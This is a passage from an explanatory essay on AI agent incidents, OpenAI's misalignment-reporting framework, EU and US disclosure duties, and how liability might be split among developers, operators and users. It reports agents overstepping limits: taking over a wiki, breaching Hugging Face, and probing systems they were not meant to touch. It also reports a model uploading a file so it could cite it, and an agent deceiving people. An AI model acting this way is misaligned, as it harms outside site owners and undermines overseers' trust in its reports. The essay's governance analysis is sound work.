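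The damage is harder to repair if the site's owner learns of it late. By then, the owner may have deleted the logs that would show what the agent did, and an exposed password may have remained in use the whole time. The developer should write to the wiki's owner on Monday, even if she can't yet explain why the assistant went there.

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI did not disclose the activity on the German wiki until Reuters reported it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said it had not done so sooner because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask the company when it had learned that its agents were using other sites and why it had not said so. Blumenthal (2026) also argued for mandatory independent audits.

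A week later came OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment teams then decide whether OpenAI should disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
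| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed time |

The larger investigations include complex cases in which OpenAI may have to notify third parties. The Hugging Face breach would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases that matter most to outside websites are therefore likely to have no deadline for a public report. OpenAI may need time to find out who was affected, and publishing details of a security flaw before its owner fixes it can cause more harm. But OpenAI could still set a deadline for privately warning the affected site.

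One of the first six cases dates from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that a model supposed to cite public data couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite the file. The public learned of this about 11 months later. OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

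### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Nolan writes that Article 55 gives them 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* instead attributes the deadlines to the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed. If the deadlines come from the code, it is less clear which deadlines apply to companies that haven't signed it.

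Those deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it received it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. A report to the Commission also doesn't guarantee that the wiki's owner will be told about the incident.

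No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told her that existing US transparency laws would not cover them and that legislators should expand those laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) listed one of these laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, among the legal requirements its safety practices had to meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies. If Johnston is right, a company could comply with these laws without telling anyone that its agents had taken over a small website.

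Older laws may apply even where no AI law does. The state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### Who should answer for harm to an outside site

A court can't hold the agent responsible, because an AI system is not a legal person. Criminal charges against a company are difficult, since many offences depend on what someone knew or intended. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that a hacking offence requires a person to hack knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. But the attorney Joanna Smykowski told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility just by saying that its AI acted on its own. Claims for compensation can often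 rest on carelessness rather than intent.

The argument for holding the model's developer responsible is that only the developer can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and no customer could have corrected that. But a developer may know little about how someone else has set up an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so it would be hard to decide which company should be held responsible for the attack on Shambaugh.

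Operators choose an agent's access and are usually the only ones who can stop it quickly. AISI accepts that its test design enabled its agents' behaviour to some degree. Tom's Guide reports that Meta blamed a similar incident on Irregular, which had accidentally given Meta's model internet access. But an operator can take reasonable care and still be surprised, as AISI was when an agent began to deceive people without being told to.

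When an agent works through a user's accounts, the user is the easiest party to connect to its actions. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case treated users as the ones who entered the store, though it concerned one anti-hacking law and an agent that acted through the user's own computer. Making users pay for every mistake would be harsh on someone like Robb, who approved automatic messages without realising what they could contain. It would also give companies less reason to make their permission prompts clear.

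It seems fairest to divide responsibility by what each party could have prevented. A developer would answer for a model that ignores a clear limit, an operator for access the task didn't need, and a user for actions they knowingly requested. Nearly all the responsibility for the Hugging Face breach would fall on OpenAI, because it both built the models and ran the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

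The owner of a small wiki has no such bargaining power, and a few hours of cleaning up are rarely worth a lawsuit. The developer is both the operator and the user of her assistant, so she should contact the owner and fix the pages. If the assistant ignored an explicit instruction not to post on other sites, the company that made the model should share the blame, but the wiki's owner shouldn't have to wait for repairs while the developer and the company settle that.
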